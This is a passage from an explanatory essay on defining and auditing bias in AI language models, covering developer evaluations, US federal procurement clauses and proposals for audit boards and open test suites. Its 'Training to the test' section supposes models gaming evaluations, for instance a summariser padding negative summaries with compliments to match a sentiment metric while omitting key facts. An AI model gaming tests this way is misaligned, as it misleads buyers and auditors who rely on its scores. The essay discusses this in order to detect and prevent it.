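A definition also has to fix the settings of the system under test, because they are part of the measurement. Anthropic tested its own models with the Claude app's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), which it had recently updated to ask for even-handed behaviour. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect results, so some of the 5 or 6 point gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from the prompt. The prompt can't explain the whole ranking, though,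 because Gemini scored highest despite not having one.

In a third approach, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users whether they perceived a slant. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. Perceived slant is a reasonable measure of trust but a poor measure of accuracy, since people may see a slant in a correct answer that they dislike.

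### Unbiased AI in federal contracts

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told US agencies to require two "unbiased AI principles" whenever they buy a language model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires the model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. OMB wants agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, but it sets no unit or threshold for measuring bias.

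The meaning of neutrality changed as agencies applied it. OMB's principle partly concerns intentions, because it forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" that the user can't see or hasn't asked for. A model that picked up a slant from its training data by accident might not break that rule. In a contract clause from May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This requirement covers outputs regardless of intent, so a paired test can check it. The same test can't show whether a developer intended a slant, as OMB's wording requires.

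The department's wording creates a new problem because some viewpoints are false. Suppose official figures show that unemployment fell last year, and one party insists that it rose. A model that reports the figures disfavours that party's viewpoint, and one that treats both claims as equally good breaks the requirement to be accurate. The clause includes both requirements but no rule for deciding between them.

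The department also wants its purchasing staff to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but for bias it asks only for tests and a plan to reduce it. Contractors must correct "material instances of systematic bias", and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The department doesn't say how large a bias has to be before it is material.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved away from the term. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the agency's June 2026 draft barred contractors from introducing partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other settings. The draft would also have let the government test models for bias without disclosing its benchmarks, data or methods. CGP (2026), a coalition of contractors,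 objected that companies that only integrate or use someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. Contractors also have seven days to report a change that "materially increases" bias in the outputs. GSA removed the contested standard but kept obligations that depend on having one, so a contractor can't know whether to report an update that raises a model's score on OpenAI's scale from 0.10 to 0.12.

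### Who should write the definitions

Developers can write definitions fastest, because they have the staff and can see how people use their products. Anthropic has released its prompts and grader instructions, so anyone can rerun or change the test. It also states that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and calls for a shared standard. But developers have a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to measure, wrote the questions and used their own model as the judge. Anthropic's results place two competitors slightly ahead of Claude, so a conflict of interest doesn't always produce a flattering ranking, but buyers shouldn't have to rely on developers being impartial.

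Outside auditors have less reason to favour a product, provided that the developer can't choose a lenient auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should define their own metrics and criteria instead of just checking those the company selected. The paper is mainly about safety and security, although its categories include harm from unreliable behaviour, which would cover an assistant with a strong anchoring bias. Auditors who set their own criteria can look for faults that a company would prefer to leave out. But if every auditor does this, two audits of the same model will again be impossible to compare.

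Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Such a body could require every auditor to report a few common attributes and leave the rest of the audit up to the auditor.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board to write and revise the standards. They think publishing additional fixed standards is actively harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and produce images. They compare their board to the bodies that set accounting rules and those that oversee medicines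 and nuclear power. The board would also audit how a company builds its systems, since some problems, such as tampered training data, may be undetectable in the finished model.

A board can be slow, and companies can capture it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that capture has happened in medicine regulation. They want people harmed by AI systems, as well as those who profit from them, to have a say in what auditors check. For news summaries, that would mean including readers and the people in the news, who might care more about an omitted denial than about sentiment.

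Nobody needs permission to publish an open test suite. Forethought proposes a public set of tests for "epistemic virtues" such as calibration, clarity, precision and freedom from bias, sycophancy and manipulation, with regular league tables for journalists and others who follow the subject. It argues that a test can be useful without capturing a virtue perfectly if developers would otherwise not measure that virtue at all. That is true of a first test, but the gap between the test and the virtue matters much more once buyers rely on the league table.

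A suite's measures can also conflict with those of other organisations. To measure clarity, Forethought would penalise hedging that hides the model's position. Anthropic counts "however" and "although" statements as a sign that a model acknowledges opposing views. A model that adds a vague "however, some disagree" to every answer could score higher on Anthropic's measure and lower on Forethought's. Both organisations have to define which caveats count, even though neither measure is wrong.

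Splitting the work seems better than giving it all to one of these groups. A board with outside members could control the definition and its version number, while auditors draw fresh samples and run the test. Developers' published measures are the obvious first drafts of the definition. An open suite could provide practice material, so that a small company can find its faults before it pays for an audit.

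### Training to the test

The main argument for a shared definition is that it lets buyers compare products and stops suppliers from picking the measure that flatters them. It also lets buyers see whether a system has improved since last year. The main argument against it is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. If every audit uses the same test, developers will train their models to pass it.

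Some AI developers already train their models on the properties they measure. OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, and Anthropic rewards Claude during training for replies that fit a list of even-handed traits. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a better score on the developer's own test doesn't show whether the model has become more objective or has only learned to produce what the grader scores highly.

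Testing models on new material, the usual way to check for memorised items, solves part of the problem. This works well for news summaries, because new articles appear every day and are easy to collect.

The auditor has to keep the new articles secret until the test is over, but should then publish them so that the developer and everyone else can look for flawed items. Nobody would have noticed that the therapist and electrician question penalises sound reasoning if Knipper and colleagues had not published it. The definition should be public from the start. Under GSA's June draft, the government could have kept both its methods and its test data secret, and a contractor that failed might not have known what to fix.

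New articles don't help if the model has learned to satisfy the definition without having the property. For example, a summariser could add a compliment to every negative summary, so that the overall impression matches the article's while a serious complaint is still missing. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, and Brundage and colleagues also want protection against gaming. But changing the method makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping one instrument fixed and adding a second that changes, such as a quiz on the article's main facts for people who read only the summary. If the fixed score improves every year and the quiz results don't, developers are probably gaming the fixed instrument.

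Another objection is that it is too early to adopt a standard that people still dispute. If a board had adopted the sentiment measure in 2025, developers might have spent years matching sentiment labels while their summaries kept leaving out important facts. New York's law shows how this can happen, since it requires employers to report the ratios it specifies but gives them no similar duty to look for anything else.

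Every audit that gives a score has already used some standard, even if the standard is unwritten and perhaps examined only by the person who wrote the grader's instructions. Where people disagree deeply about the standard, the auditor can report results under two. For example, a political audit could give one figure for accuracy and another for the slant that users perceive, so that the buyer can decide which matters more.

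Giving each definition an expiry date would also address Manheim and colleagues' complaint about static standards. OMB's memorandum, for example, lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it. Manheim and colleagues also argue that different systems need different methods, which is a reason to write a separate definition for each use, all with the same eight parts. Audits of news summaries and medical notes would then have different thresholds and judges, so nobody should rank the two systems against each other.

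When a board replaces a definition, auditors should apply the old and new versions to the same outputs at least once. Suppose a service changed the impression in 7% of its summaries last year under version 1. This year, the auditor finds 6% under version 1 and 12% under version 2, which also counts omitted denials. A reader who saw only the 7% and the 12% would think the service had got worse, but the 6% shows that it probably changed little and that the new definition catches faults the old one missed.
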